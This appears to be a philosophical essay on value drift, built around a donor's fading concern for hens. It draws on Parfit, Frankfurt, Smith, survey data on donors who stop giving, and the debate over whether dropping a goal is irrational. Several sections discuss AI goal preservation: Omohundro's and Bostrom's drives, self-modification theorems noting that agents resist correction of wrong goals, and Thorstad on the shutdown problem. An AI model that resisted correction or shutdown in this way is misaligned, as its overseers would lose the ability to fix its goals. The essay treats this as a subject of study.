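Suppose *p* is "no farmed hen is suffering". In A, Maya learns that her charities don't work, but she may still think something else will, so she keeps the goal and looks for another way to reach it. In B, she becomes convinced that hens can't suffer, so she believes *p* is already true and may drop the goal. In C, she still believes that hens suffer and that somebody could prevent it, so the definition requires her to keep the goal, however good the argument that changed her mind. The definition treats C the same way as the fading concern in D and the head injury in E.

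The definition also describes what will happen before the agent drops the goal, rather than telling the agent what to do. Whether Maya has a persistent goal at 24 therefore depends on what happens to her later. If a head injury removes her concern at 40, she never had the persistent goal, even if at 24 she was exactly like another woman who kept hers for life. This is less of a problem for engineers, who can try to build a machine that meets the last condition. But nobody designed Maya to meet it, and she can't tell by introspection whether she does.

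Cohen and Levesque also allow an agent to adopt a goal relative to some further condition, which can be a belief about the world or a larger goal that this one serves. The agent may also drop such a relativised goal when the condition no longer holds. Goldman and Lang (1993), in *Intentions in Time*, describe commitment without any such condition as "fanatical". If Maya adopted her goal on the condition that animal suffering matters about as much as human suffering, she may drop it in C.

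Whether Maya can drop the goal depends on the condition attached to it. If the condition is "as long as hens can suffer and their suffering matters this much", she can drop it in B and C, but not in D or E. If it is "as long as I still feel like it", she can drop it in all of them. It is unclear from Worley's phrase "until the world changes enough" which condition he had in mind.

Goldman and Lang point out that Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal doesn't require an agent to act on the goal. Someone who agreed to help you and then waited while you did all the work would satisfy the definition. Maya could therefore have a lifelong persistent goal that hens stop suffering and never give a penny. Goldman and Lang's own version also requires the agent to commit to a plan of action, which is closer to what Worley meant by choosing altruism in every moment.

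### Wanting a swim and wanting hens not to suffer

The condition "as long as I still feel like it" suits some desires. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines wanting to swim later, when the moon rises. He may want this only if he still feels like swimming then. Parfit called such desires conditional on their own persistence, and a person who loses one no longer needs to fulfil it.

Some desires aren't conditional on our continuing to have them. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions and her fears of failing. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed. He knows they will never meet again and that his desire won't last, but he wants her to succeed even if he no longer cares by then. Similarly, someone who believes death is the end can want Venice to survive after they die, when they will no longer want anything.

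Parfit tells these desires apart by asking whether we want the thing even if we later stop wanting it. At 24, Maya will probably say she wants hens not to suffer even if she stops caring about them. Her loss of interest would not make the hens any better off. If she also wants to learn the cello, she may well say she wants to play at 40 only if she still likes it.

Parfit observes that when we expect a desire's fulfilment to give us satisfaction, the desire is often conditional on our still having it. This helps explain why people disagree about whether drift matters. If Alfrink were right that people give for admiration and other rewards, Maya's giving would be much like learning the cello, and she might lose nothing she wanted if she stopped wishing to give. If she wants the hens to be better off, she could lose something when she stops wishing to give, even though she won't mind at the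 time.

The stranger on the train also shows that wanting something unconditionally is different from wanting to keep wanting it. The traveller can do nothing more for the stranger, so her success doesn't depend on whether his sympathy lasts. Maya can do a great deal for hens as long as she cares about them, so she has a reason to preserve her concern as well as act on it.

It is less clear that her desire at 24 gives her any reason to act at 40. Parfit imagines paying for fifty years into a fund to preserve Venice, then finding a new passion and no longer caring about the city, and asks whether he still has a reason to pay. One reply he considers is that we can ignore a desire we lost by changing our minds about what is worth desiring, because it rested on a judgement we now reject. He finds this plausible except in the minority of cases where we regard the change of mind as a corruption.

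This would allow Maya to stop giving in C. It doesn't settle D, in which she may never have rejected the judgement that animals deserve her help. If asked at 40, she might agree that hens matter but not want to talk about it. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, attributes to Parfit the broader thesis that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about, and doubts his case for it. If that thesis is true, a requirement based on Maya's caring ends when she stops caring, which is when she would need it.

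### Boredom with an end

Sometimes a desire fades because the person has become bored. Frankfurt thought that we need final ends partly to protect us from boredom. Rousse quotes him as saying that avoiding boredom is "a profound and compelling human need", and reports that he connected it with the instinct for self-preservation. Someone who cared about nothing would have nothing they had to do, and their life would be a series of unconnected moments.

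Elijah Millgram, in "On Being Bored Out of Your Mind" (2004), replied that final ends can become boring too, and that this can be a good reason to drop them. A creature with fixed ends will do well only in the sort of world those ends suit, but people's surroundings change, so they often have to find new things to pursue. Boredom pushes them away from ends that have stopped working for them, and interest draws them towards others. Millgram's person therefore treats a fading desire as information about whether an end still works for them, whereas Frankfurt's person treats it as a lapse to put right.

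Millgram's view is convincing for many pursuits. If a chess player has spent ten years on the game and now dreads every tournament, it would be strange to advise them to refresh their desire to play. They have learned something about what chess does for them, and they probably wanted to play only as long as they enjoyed it.

But Maya's boredom isn't evidence about what hens feel. Yao, in *Boredom and the Divided Mind*, observes that we are often bored by what we know would be best to do. People get bored in safety briefings, for example, even when they know they should listen. If worthwhile things are often boring, becoming bored with something is weak evidence that it isn't worth doing.

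Maya's boredom may be better evidence about her role than about her cause. She could be tired of reading charity reports without being tired of the cause, and if she became interested again after moving to undercover investigations, she was bored with the activity, not the cause. Even if the whole subject bores her, she might decide that someone else should run the campaign while she keeps funding it. Millgram could fairly reply that few people can spend decades serving an end that no longer interests them, and that those who try may burn out, as some of the people Jurczyk interviewed said they had. That would be a reason to expect Maya to stop, and perhaps to forgive her, but it wouldn't show that she had been wrong to want what she wanted.

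### Caring about hens or about whatever is good

So far Maya has cared about something specific, the suffering of hens. She might also care about doing good, whatever that turns out to involve. Philosophers call the first kind of concern "de re" (about the thing) and the second "de dicto" (about what is said). Suppose you think Anna is the neediest person in your street, then discover that Ben is needier. If you wanted to help Anna in particular, you will still want to help her. If you wanted to help whoever was neediest, you will help Ben instead, and you won't feel that you have abandoned anything.

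Someone who cares about hens in particular has good reason to dread being persuaded that human welfare counts for far more than theirs. At 24, Maya can see that if a philosophical argument ever persuades her of this, the hens will lose her donations, even if the argument is sound. Someone who cares only about whatever is good would see the same change as a success, provided the argument is sound, because she would stop sending her money to the wrong place.

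The proviso matters. In the earlier scoring example, moving her money to the charity for people gains 4 points if the argument is sound (5 instead of 1) and loses 3 if it is unsound (5 instead of 8). Let *q* be the chance that an argument which persuades her is sound. On average she gains 4*q* − 3(1 − *q*), which is positive only if *q* is above 3/7, or about 43%. This calculation assumes we can compare the two moral views on a single scale, which many philosophers doubt. But the example shows that even someone who cares only about the good as such should fear being persuaded if most of the arguments that would persuade her are bad.

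Critics of the fear of value drift tend to assume that people care about the good as such, meaning whatever turns out to be good. Worley described people who fear drift as worrying that they might "decide they were wrong", as if they would most want to avoid being wrong. A person who loves hens may care more about the hens. It therefore matters whether she ought to care about the good as such, and some philosophers think she shouldn't.

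### The charge of fetishism

Michael Smith made this charge in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He imagines a voter who plans to vote for a libertarian party until someone convinces them to support the social democrats. The argument shows that the voter's values were mistaken, not that the social democrats would better promote those values. A good and strong-willed voter will then want to vote for the social democrats, and Smith asks what explains this reliable change in motivation.

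One possible explanation is that the voter always wanted to do whatever is right, and has now changed their mind about what that is. Smith objected that the voter would then care about their new values only because promoting them is right. He thought good people care directly about honesty, justice and the wellbeing of their friends and children, and he called caring only about doing what is right, whatever it may be, "a fetish or moral vice". He compared it to Bernard Williams's example of a man who saves his drowning wife both because she is his wife and because morality permits saving one's wife in such situations. Williams said this man has one thought too many.

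Smith thought instead that the judgement itself motivates the voter. On this view, anyone who judges that something is right is motivated to do it, unless they are being irrational. Maya could therefore respond to the argument in C without having cared about the good as such. Once the argument convinced her, she would begin to care directly about the people she could help.

But this explains only how she would change after accepting the argument, not why, at 24, she would be glad to know that a sound argument might change her. She doesn't yet have the judgement that would give her the new concern, and her particular concern for hens counts against the change. To welcome the change in advance, she seems to need some wish to get things right, which is close to what Smith called a fetish.

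Hallvard Lillehammer (1997) replied that this wish is often admirable. Suppose a father discovers that his son is a murderer who will escape punishment unless the father goes to the police. He loves his son and so is reluctant to go, and he may feel little for anyone else involved. If he goes because it is right, it would be harsh to accuse him of a fetish. The same wish could help Maya in D keep giving through a few years in which she felt nothing for hens.

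Sigrún Svavarsdóttir (1999) argued that a wish to be moral can lead someone to care about something new for its own sake, not merely as a means to being moral. A person might start visiting a lonely neighbour out of duty, then become fond of them and care about them directly. Likewise, Maya's wish to do good might lead her to malaria charities after C, and she could then come to care about the children they protect for their own sake.

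Vanessa Carbonell (2013) pointed out that, on one prominent account, the morally best people are driven by the desire that Smith condemned. Because it would be very puzzling if the best people had a serious moral defect, she concluded that the desire needn't be a fetish. These replies leave Smith with a good case against someone who cares about nothing except being right, but most altruists are not like this.

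Brian Weatherson also makes the charge of fetishism in "Running Risks Morally" (2014) and *Normative Externalism* (2019), against philosophers who advise people to hedge when they are unsure about morality. For example, a diner who thinks eating meat is probably fine might give it up anyway, in case it is seriously wrong. Weatherson objects that the diner's motive would be to avoid wrongdoing as such, and that good people don't need this motive.

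Weatherson thought that uncertainty about facts is different. If Maya is only 80% sure that hens can suffer, she can still give money to protect them simply because she cares about suffering, without thinking about right and wrong. In the scoring example, she can therefore take account of the uncertainty behind B out of that same concern. But if she is unsure how much weight animal suffering deserves, as she might be before C, he would say that hedging requires her to care about the good as such.

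This contrast may be too sharp. Someone who is unsure how much hens matter could care about them a moderate amount, and that amount could rise or fall as they hear more arguments. Many people seem to feel this way about fish. Maya would never need to think about rightness.

Weatherson is surely right, though, that a strong wish to do what is right can lead people astray when their moral beliefs are bad. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes it is wrong to help Jim escape from slavery. When he gets the chance to give Jim up, he can't bring himself to do it, and he thinks this shows he is weak. Jonathan Bennett used the episode in "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974) to show how sympathy can conflict with a bad morality. If Huck had cared more about doing right as such, he would have betrayed his friend.

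But the slaveholders in Huck's town also had particular concerns, including one for their own property, and it would have been better if somebody had argued them out of it. At 24, Maya can't be sure whether the argument in C would put her in Huck's position or theirs. If she cares about both hens and being right, she has reason to hear the argument out and to check it carefully before she moves her money.

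## Why someone who wants an outcome would guard the wish for it

Maya has a reason to protect her concern for hens even if she sees nothing valuable in the concern itself. At 24 she could reason like this:

- I want hens to suffer less, in later years as well as this year.
- What I do in later years will affect how much they suffer.
- What I do then will depend on what I value then.
- So I have a reason now to make sure that I will still value this.

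On this argument, her concern helps the hens much as her salary does, and they will get less from her if she loses either. On Frankfurt's account, people who care about something also want to go on wanting it, but this argument doesn't require that of her. She could find her own soft-heartedness embarrassing and still guard it for the sake of the hens.

The argument comes from writing about artificial agents. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) uses the word "drives" for tendencies that a system will have unless something counteracts them, and argues that protecting its own goals is one of them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture on that paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against what it used to want. Even a subtle change of goals could be very bad by the agent's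 present standards, because it would affect everything the agent did afterwards.

Bostrom restricted the argument to final goals. An agent that wants to achieve its final goals should be willing to change its instrumental ones whenever it learns of a better method. So in A, the argument gives Maya no reason to stay loyal to charities that don't work.

Bostrom also thought that for some agents, keeping their goals would matter more than surviving. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy is deleted, as long as the other copies have the same goal. Maya presumably wants to stay alive for many reasons, but a large bequest from a donor who died at 40 could help the hens more than a donor who lived another forty years but had stopped caring about them.

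### Gandhi and the pill

The same point applies to a person. *Preference stability* retells a well-known story in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to be murdered and expects that he would murder people if he took it. He might be delighted with the pill after taking it, but that gives him no reason to take it now.

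*Preference stability* applies the same reasoning to an imaginary machine that always does what it expects will produce the most paperclips. By default, the machine would refuse any change that made it stop pursuing paperclips, because it would expect fewer of them as a result. The argument doesn't depend on the goal being admirable.

Even a very intelligent machine that wants to make paperclips may have no reason to give up that goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers such a machine wondering whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To decide, it needs a criterion for comparing the two. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so the criterion is still the number of paperclips, and by that criterion keeping its current goal will usually be best.

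The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't rise above this narrow view and switch to the worthier goal. Häggström replied that a machine that switched would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal would have been more like "make paperclips until you find something worthier, and then pursue that".

This reply resembles the claim that anyone who stops caring never truly cared, but it is more reasonable here because the example stipulates the machine's goal. Nobody has stipulated Maya's goal, and everything she has done by 24 might fit both "help hens" and "help hens until I find something worthier". She may not know which describes her better. Bostrom suggested that people often seem happy to let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are and want to be able to correct their beliefs about them. Gandhi has no such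 doubts in the story, and the pill wouldn't teach him anything about what he values.

### Judging by present or later values

We can state the difference between Gandhi and someone who would take the pill with two formulas. Let *s*ₜ be the state of the world in period *t*. Let *V*₀(*s*ₜ) be how good that state is according to the agent's present values, and *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ) how good it is according to the values the agent will have by then. An agent like Gandhi chooses the plan that maximises

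*E*[Σ *V*₀(*s*ₜ)],

where Σ means the sum over all periods and *E* means the expected value, an average weighted by probability. An agent that judges each period by the values it will have at the time maximises

*E*[Σ *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ)].

The two agents agree as long as their values can't change. Suppose a pill would make Maya perfectly content however hens are treated. By her present values, each of the next three decades scores 6 if she keeps caring and 2 if she stops. By the values the pill would give her, each decade scores 10. Using the first formula, she compares 18 with 6 and refuses the pill, but using the second, she compares 18 with 30 and takes it. An agent that follows the second formula would accept any values that are easy to satisfy.

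The second formula is a terrible guide for someone who wants to help hens, but it isn't always foolish. If Maya could learn to enjoy cheap wine as much as expensive wine, she would probably be wise to do so. She wants to drink good wine in the future only if she still wants it then, and the same is true of playing the cello. The argument for goal preservation doesn't apply to such desires.

Omohundro gives the related example of a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If its goal is to maximize the number in the register, it can increase the number without playing, but this achieves nothing if its goal is to win games. Similarly, a donor who wants fewer hens in cages has much more reason to refuse a pill that produces a feeling of generosity than a donor who wants to feel generous.

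### When changing oneself is harmless

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned Omohundro's argument into theorems. In the paper's model, an agent's utility function gives what happens at each step a score from 0 to 1. Whenever the agent acts, it can also choose its utility function for the next step, or the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that it will follow.

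Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then. It types the command and is satisfied from then on, whatever happens on the board.
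- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts its later actions as if its present policy would always choose them. It therefore sees no difference between changing itself and staying the same, and may do either.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts that its later actions will follow its later policy. It leaves the command alone, because a successor that is pleased with every position would play worse chess.

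In the model, each step counts for γ times as much as the step before, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The highest possible total is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. The hedonistic agent can secure this total by typing the command, so nothing it could do on the chessboard would score higher by its own measure.

The proof about realistic agents is by contradiction. Suppose a realistic agent that has chosen optimally so far picks a successor that would act badly, by the original utility function, after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so this mistake lowers the expected total utility. A successor that kept the original policy would have done better, so the agent's choice wasn't optimal. The same reasoning applies to the successor's choice of its own successor, and so on. A realistic agent may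 still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

Everitt and colleagues concluded that an agent's ability to change itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of the changes and judges them by its current utility function. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds the assumption that the agent's goals don't favour the change. A person who wants to become more compassionate doesn't meet that assumption, but few people would criticise them for it.

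In case D, Maya resembles the ignorant agent, which has no wish to lose its goals but doesn't see that its choices put them at risk. At 24 she cares about hens and judges her plans partly by how they will affect hens, but she takes on a mortgage and a new set of friends without asking how these will affect her concern. Savoie's acquaintances who had been sure they would never cut back may have made the same mistake.

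The theorem about realistic agents proves less than it might seem to, because Everitt and colleagues judged an agent's performance by its original utility function. They called the good performance of realistic agents nearly tautological. They also noted that a realistic agent will resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong goal, and that it will have an incentive to become an agent that doesn't learn if its utility function is supposed to change as it learns more.

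### Small errors that grow

A realistic agent in this model always chooses the best available action, which nobody does. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines agents that fall slightly short of this standard and finds that the outcome depends heavily on how they fall short.

If the agent chooses actions that can be worse than the best one by a small amount ε, its losses can grow exponentially. By step *t* it may lose as much as ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of everything it could have gained. Because of discounting, a loss at step *t* counts for only γᵗ⁻¹ times its full size when the agent looks ahead from the start, so an enormous loss in the distant future can look like a tiny error today. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45, and it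 reaches the maximum of 10 by step 67.

Agents that choose perfectly but have slightly inaccurate knowledge do much better. For example, an agent whose utility function is wrong by at most ε can lose up to about 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 with the same numbers, and the possible loss doesn't grow over time. The agent keeps its nearly correct values because it would see changing them as a mistake.

Tětek and colleagues described the worst case and didn't claim that every imperfect agent would do this badly. They also assumed that the agent can change anything about itself at any time and that nobody corrects it. Maya can't rewrite her values at will, and her friends might notice if she changed. Still, their result fits the way people describe drift. If Maya gives little thought to what she will be doing in twenty years, each choice that weakens her concern can seem almost harmless, so she can drift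 without ever making one disastrous choice.

### A reason that other reasons can outweigh

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tested how far the argument holds if we know nothing about what an agent wants. Gallow imagined an agent called Sia whose desires are chosen at random. Sia can keep her present desires and later choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, or change her desires, in which case she will choose *a*.

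Suppose she cares only about which prize she gets. Half of the time she prefers *a*, and doesn't mind whether her desires change. The other half of the time she prefers *b*, so she keeps her desires. If she might also care about whether her desires change, there are three outcomes to compare: keeping her desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If she keeps her desires, she can have whichever of the first two she prefers. If we draw the strength of her desire for each outcome independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be her favourite, so she will keep her desires two times in three.

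Gallow thought this bias towards keeping one's desires would appear in many other decisions, but it is far from universal. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can't pursue her goal without changing it. She wants only to press the button on her left as often as possible, but pressing it makes her want only to press the one on her right, and pressing that one makes her want to press the left one again.

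Maya's desires aren't random, so two in three isn't an estimate of how likely she is to protect them. She has a stronger reason than Sia to protect them, because what she wants will take decades and her later choices will affect it. Gallow's more general point, that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing, still applies to her. Most people could achieve more of their goals as billionaires, but they don't try to become billionaires because it would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, Maya might agree that a lasting concern for hens would be useful and still decide against spending every weekend with other activists to maintain it.

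Sometimes an agent can best serve its present goals by replacing them. According to *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), a rational agent should change its utility function only if it expects the change to serve its current one better. This can happen if others who can at least partly see its goals will treat it better after the change. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that orders the paperclip maximiser to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the powerful machine will destroy it and every paperclip in reach. If it obeys, it will get a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maximiser agrees because doing so will result in more paperclips.

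Omohundro also mentions an agent that acquires a desire for revenge and lets its enemies know. It would now retaliate even when doing so would harm it, so they have more reason to leave it alone.

Bostrom's example of parenthood is more familiar. Someone deciding whether to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake, even if they don't particularly like children now. They may want to become a person who loves someone in that way, or to experience being a parent, which involves such a change. If Maya is considering having a child at 32, she may foresee that the child will compete with the hens for her money and attention. She can go ahead without mistaking her present values, because she never cared only about hens.

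### How many donors stop

The strength of Maya's reason also depends on how likely she is to stop. Savoie sorted 38 acquaintances into two groups. The first contained 16 people who gave about half their income or put doing good first in most of their big decisions, and 9 of them (56%) were still doing so after five years. The second contained 22 people who gave about a tenth or were committed to a similar degree, and 8 of them (36%) still were.

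These numbers are too small to support much. If two more people in the first group had stopped, its figure would have been 44%, and most of the difference between the groups would have disappeared. Savoie also included only people he had met in his first year in the movement and knew well enough to follow. He suspected he tended to stay friends with the more dedicated ones, which would make the sample look more loyal than the movement as a whole. On the other hand, people who had unusually demanding lives at the start may have cut back without caring any less.

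Estimates from larger samples vary widely with the method. *EA Survey 2018 Series How long do EAs stay in EA* estimated from survey data that about 60% of effective altruists were still involved after four or five years. Tracking people by their email addresses gave 16%, but some who seemed to have left had probably just changed address. Records from Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income, gave 74%. That figure came from extending a single year's trend over the whole period and was probably too high.

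*More empirical data on 'value drift'* (Todd, 2020) reviews several estimates of how many people drop out, some previously unpublished. The new samples suggested lower rates than the earlier ones, and Todd became more optimistic about highly engaged people.

More recent evidence is less encouraging. Giving What We Can's *GWWC's 2025 Impact Evaluation Executive Summary* reports that people drop out of the 10% pledge faster than the organisation had estimated. Those who stay give more over time, and people who tried a temporary pledge first are much more likely to stay than the average pledger. The trial may strengthen their commitment, or it may discourage people from taking the full pledge if they would have dropped it anyway.

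These rates matter to the organisation as well as to donors. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) estimated that each dollar the organisation spent led to about six dollars in donations to highly effective charities. It also estimated how much an average pledger gives over a lifetime. If pledgers stop sooner than expected, each new pledge is worth less.

But a member who stops reporting donations hasn't necessarily stopped giving. In the comments on *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization*, one member said they had kept the pledge for ten years but hardly ever reported a donation. Another preferred one-off causes to registered charities. All of these figures also measure the risk that someone will stop, which is higher than the risk that their values will drift.

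### What thirty years of giving is worth

Suppose Maya plans to give $5,000 a year for 30 years, a total of $150,000. Savoie's figures suggest that about half of donors stop within five years. If half of those remaining stop in every later five-year period too, about 13% stop each year, and the expected total is

5,000 × (1 + 2^(−1/5) + 2^(−2/5) + … + 2^(−29/5)) ≈ $38,000.

The expected loss to the hens is therefore about $112,000 of what she means to give them. If she could halve her yearly chance of stopping, the expected total would rise by about $29,000, to about $67,000. By her present values, that gain would be worth some effort.

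Assuming a constant rate is probably too gloomy. *More empirical data on value drift* argues that someone who has been involved for a year is much more likely to drop out in the next year than someone who has been involved for ten. If half of donors stop in the first five years but only 3% a year stop after that, the expected total is about $64,000. The calculation also leaves out donors who give more as they get older. If ten people each give $5,000, five of them stop and one of the others raises her gift to $30,000, the total stays the same.

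The argument is weaker if other people would do the work anyway. If there is an 80% chance that another donor would replace whatever Maya stops giving, the expected loss to the hens falls from $112,000 to about $22,000. But the hens still lose if that donor would otherwise have given the money to a different charity for hens. And if everyone in a small movement expects someone else to replace the lost donations, nobody may do it.

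The calculation also treats every donor who stops as a loss. In A, and in B if her concern was suffering, Maya loses nothing by her original values when she stops. In C, the change is a loss by the values she had at 24 and a gain by the values she has at 40. The formula with *V*₀ counts it as a loss only because it uses the younger Maya's values throughout. It doesn't show that she was better informed or that the older Maya is irrational to drop the goal.

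If all Maya wants at 24 is to help hens, the four steps she went through at the beginning give her a reason to avoid the philosophy seminar where she would hear the argument in C, just as they give Gandhi a reason to refuse the pill. But the pill would make Gandhi want to kill whether or not there was any good reason to. If only a sound argument would change Maya's mind at the seminar, the seminar isn't much like the pill, yet the four steps apply to both in the same way.

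## Whether giving up a goal can be irrational

Maya may have a good reason to guard her concern for hens and still not be irrational if she gives it up. Omohundro and Bostrom expected rational agents to preserve their goals because this makes them more likely to achieve those goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reply that an agent who drops a goal doesn't thereby fail to do anything its own goals require. They had superintelligent machines in mind, but their argument is about rational agents in general.

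Their example is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night, she decides to abandon this goal. On Tuesday, a friend offers her cake and she declines. On Monday night there was no cake to eat, and by Tuesday eating cake was no longer her goal. The timing problem is that if dropping a goal is irrational, there should be a time when the agent is being irrational, and there doesn't seem to be one.

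Southan and colleagues argue that rationality doesn't forbid dropping a goal. They grant that keeping one is usually rational, because an agent that keeps a goal is normally more likely to achieve it.

Their argument relies on a distinction between two kinds of rationality. Means-rationality is adopting suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are, while ends-rationality is choosing the ends themselves on the basis of reasons. If Ronya dropped her goal on a whim, we might criticise her ends-rationality. But Omohundro and Bostrom can't rely on that criticism, because their argument is supposed to cover agents with any goal, including agents that never ask whether their goals are worth having. Ends-rationality also wouldn't reliably support their argument, since an agent that responds to reasons for and against its goals will sometimes find a reason to drop one.

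### Taking the means or dropping the end

Philosophers disagree about what means-rationality requires. Suppose a man intends to poison his neighbour and believes he must buy poison to do it. On the narrow-scope reading, because he has this end and this belief, rationality requires him to buy the poison. On the wide-scope reading, rationality only requires him not to combine the end and the belief with a failure to intend the means. If *E* is having the end, *B* is believing that the means is necessary, *M* is intending the means and *O* stands for "rationality requires that", the two readings are:

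- narrow scope: (*E* ∧ *B*) → *O*(*M*)
- wide scope: *O*((*E* ∧ *B*) → *M*)

The wide-scope reading lets the man comply by giving up the murder. This seems right, and it fits Raz's point in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* that a murderer can't give himself a reason to poison someone just by making it his goal to kill them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* points out a third way to comply: to stop believing that the means is necessary. Suppose Maya intends to help hens and believes she must give money to do so, but doesn't intend to give any. She could start giving, stop intending to help, or persuade herself that the hens don't need her money. All three would remove the conflict, but the last looks like wishful thinking. Critics of the wide-scope reading object that it treats these responses as equally good.

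A similar complaint applies to dropping the end. If Maya stops caring about hens on the day the bill for her new kitchen arrives, her ends and means are consistent again, but she doesn't seem to have reasoned well. A defender of the wide-scope reading can agree and call her mistake a failure of ends-rationality, because she may have abandoned a worthwhile end for a bad reason.

The wide-scope reading therefore supports Southan and colleagues' position. If an agent can always satisfy the requirement by giving up the end, then doing so does not violate it.

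### Marian and the blue wall

One critic replied with a case in which the agent gives up a goal less directly. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish the wall, but she doesn't press it. She paints diligently on the first day, and on the second she no longer wants a blue wall, so the timing argument implies that she is never irrational. The critic thinks she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she keeps her goal.

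Southan and colleagues call this kind of reply the "delay objection". They accept that it is normally irrational to deprive your future self of something your goal requires. If Marian threw away her paint on the first night, for example, she would wake up still wanting a blue wall but unable to produce one. But they make an exception when what she will lack is the goal itself. If she loses the goal, she will never fail at something she is still trying to do.

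The critic answers that Marian is irrational because, on the first day, she fails to take a means that she knows is necessary. Failing to achieve a goal does not make someone irrational, the critic argues, since Marian might do everything right and still have a storm ruin the wall.

This answer is convincing, and we can test it by changing the story. Suppose Marian throws away her paint on the first night, fully expecting to want a blue wall in the morning. While she sleeps, a small stroke that nobody could have predicted removes the goal. She never wakes up wanting a wall she can't paint, but she was still irrational to throw away the paint, so her irrationality that night can't depend on what she wanted the next day.

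A more exact statement of the requirement gives the same result. *An alternative norm of intention consistency* discusses a version by the philosopher John Broome. Slightly simplified, it holds that rationality requires you to intend a means at a given time if, at that time:

- you intend the end;
- you believe that without the means, the end won't come about; and
- you believe that the means won't come about unless you intend it now.

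On the first day, Marian intends the end, a blue wall. She believes that it depends on the means, pressing the button, and that she will press the button only if she intends to. Rationality therefore requires her to intend to press it, but she doesn't. The requirement applies only to her attitudes on the first day, regardless of what she will want on the second, and it has no exception for means that consist in keeping a goal.

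The timing argument seems right about Ronya but wrong about Marian. Ronya's goal is gone once she decides to drop it. Marian still wants a blue wall while refusing to do what that requires, and she could still comply by immediately ceasing to want one.

The difference between them can be very small. If Ronya decides at ten o'clock that she will drop her goal at eleven, she spends an hour in Marian's position. That hour matters in the same way under any requirement to keep one's attitudes consistent. Someone who holds two contradictory beliefs is inconsistent until they give one of them up, even if they plan to do so later that day.

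### Why a rational agent would drop a goal

Even if Ronya may drop her goal, the goal gives her no reason to. Several readers objected that the timing argument fits only extremely short-sighted agents. Suppose a machine can choose between two actions that each produce ten paperclips today, but one of them also replaces its goal with baking cakes. If it counts only today's paperclips, it will be indifferent between them. If it counts a week's paperclips and can make ten a day, it will compare 70 with 10 and keep its goal.

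Southan answered that the argument is only that an agent wouldn't be irrational for changing its goal, and is not a prediction about what any agent will do. This answers the objection, but it doesn't refute much of Omohundro's prediction, because the paperclip machine will usually keep its goal whether or not dropping it would be irrational.

An agent with several goals is in a different position, because one goal can give it a reason to drop another. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, cites the timing argument and Gallow's work as pushback against the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reason to preserve itself. Thorstad adds that an agent may have many goals, some of which conflict with self-preservation. We therefore can't infer that it will try to preserve itself just because that would serve one of them. Similar reasoning applies to keeping a goal. If finishing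 the wall would make Marian miss her sister's wedding, she has a good reason to stop wanting it blue, and she can do so without questioning her other goals.

This is how people usually drop goals, and nobody finds it puzzling. Maya, who never cared only about hens, could do the same.

### Failing at a goal one no longer has

Southan and colleagues also answer what they call the "goal-first objection", the view that what matters is the goal, not whether the agent still has it. One reader gave a numerical version of this objection. Suppose Ronya wants to minimise the number of times that someone offers her cake and she doesn't eat it. On Monday night she predicts no failures if she keeps the goal and one if she abandons it. If she judges by the goal she has on Monday, she will keep it.

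Southan counted no failures either way. When Ronya declines the cake on Tuesday, she fails to meet the goal, but it is no longer her goal. She can foresee this on Monday, so she can treat the refused cake as irrelevant.

Whether this is right depends on what Ronya wanted. If her desire for cake was conditional on its own persistence, in Parfit's phrase, she lost nothing by refusing it. But Marian may want the wall to be blue because the neighbours have to look at it, and Maya wants hens to suffer less even if she stops caring about them. The caged hens Maya foresees in sixteen years' time are what she wants to prevent, so it would be odd for her to disregard them because she will have stopped caring by then.

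Southan's way of counting suits an agent whose only aim is never to fail at whatever it is currently trying to do. Such an agent could easily achieve that aim by wanting nothing, but most people who want something aim to get it.

Southan also offered other explanations of why someone might protect a goal. A person who believes that murder is wrong has a reason not to become a murderer, which would explain why Gandhi refuses the pill. Losing a goal might also make someone's life go worse. Southan imagines the last human on earth giving up the goal of having consistent values. If consistency was good for that person, they have made a mistake about their own wellbeing, but they have not failed at means-rationality. Neither explanation can support a claim about all rational agents, since some agents may have no moral beliefs and no wellbeing.

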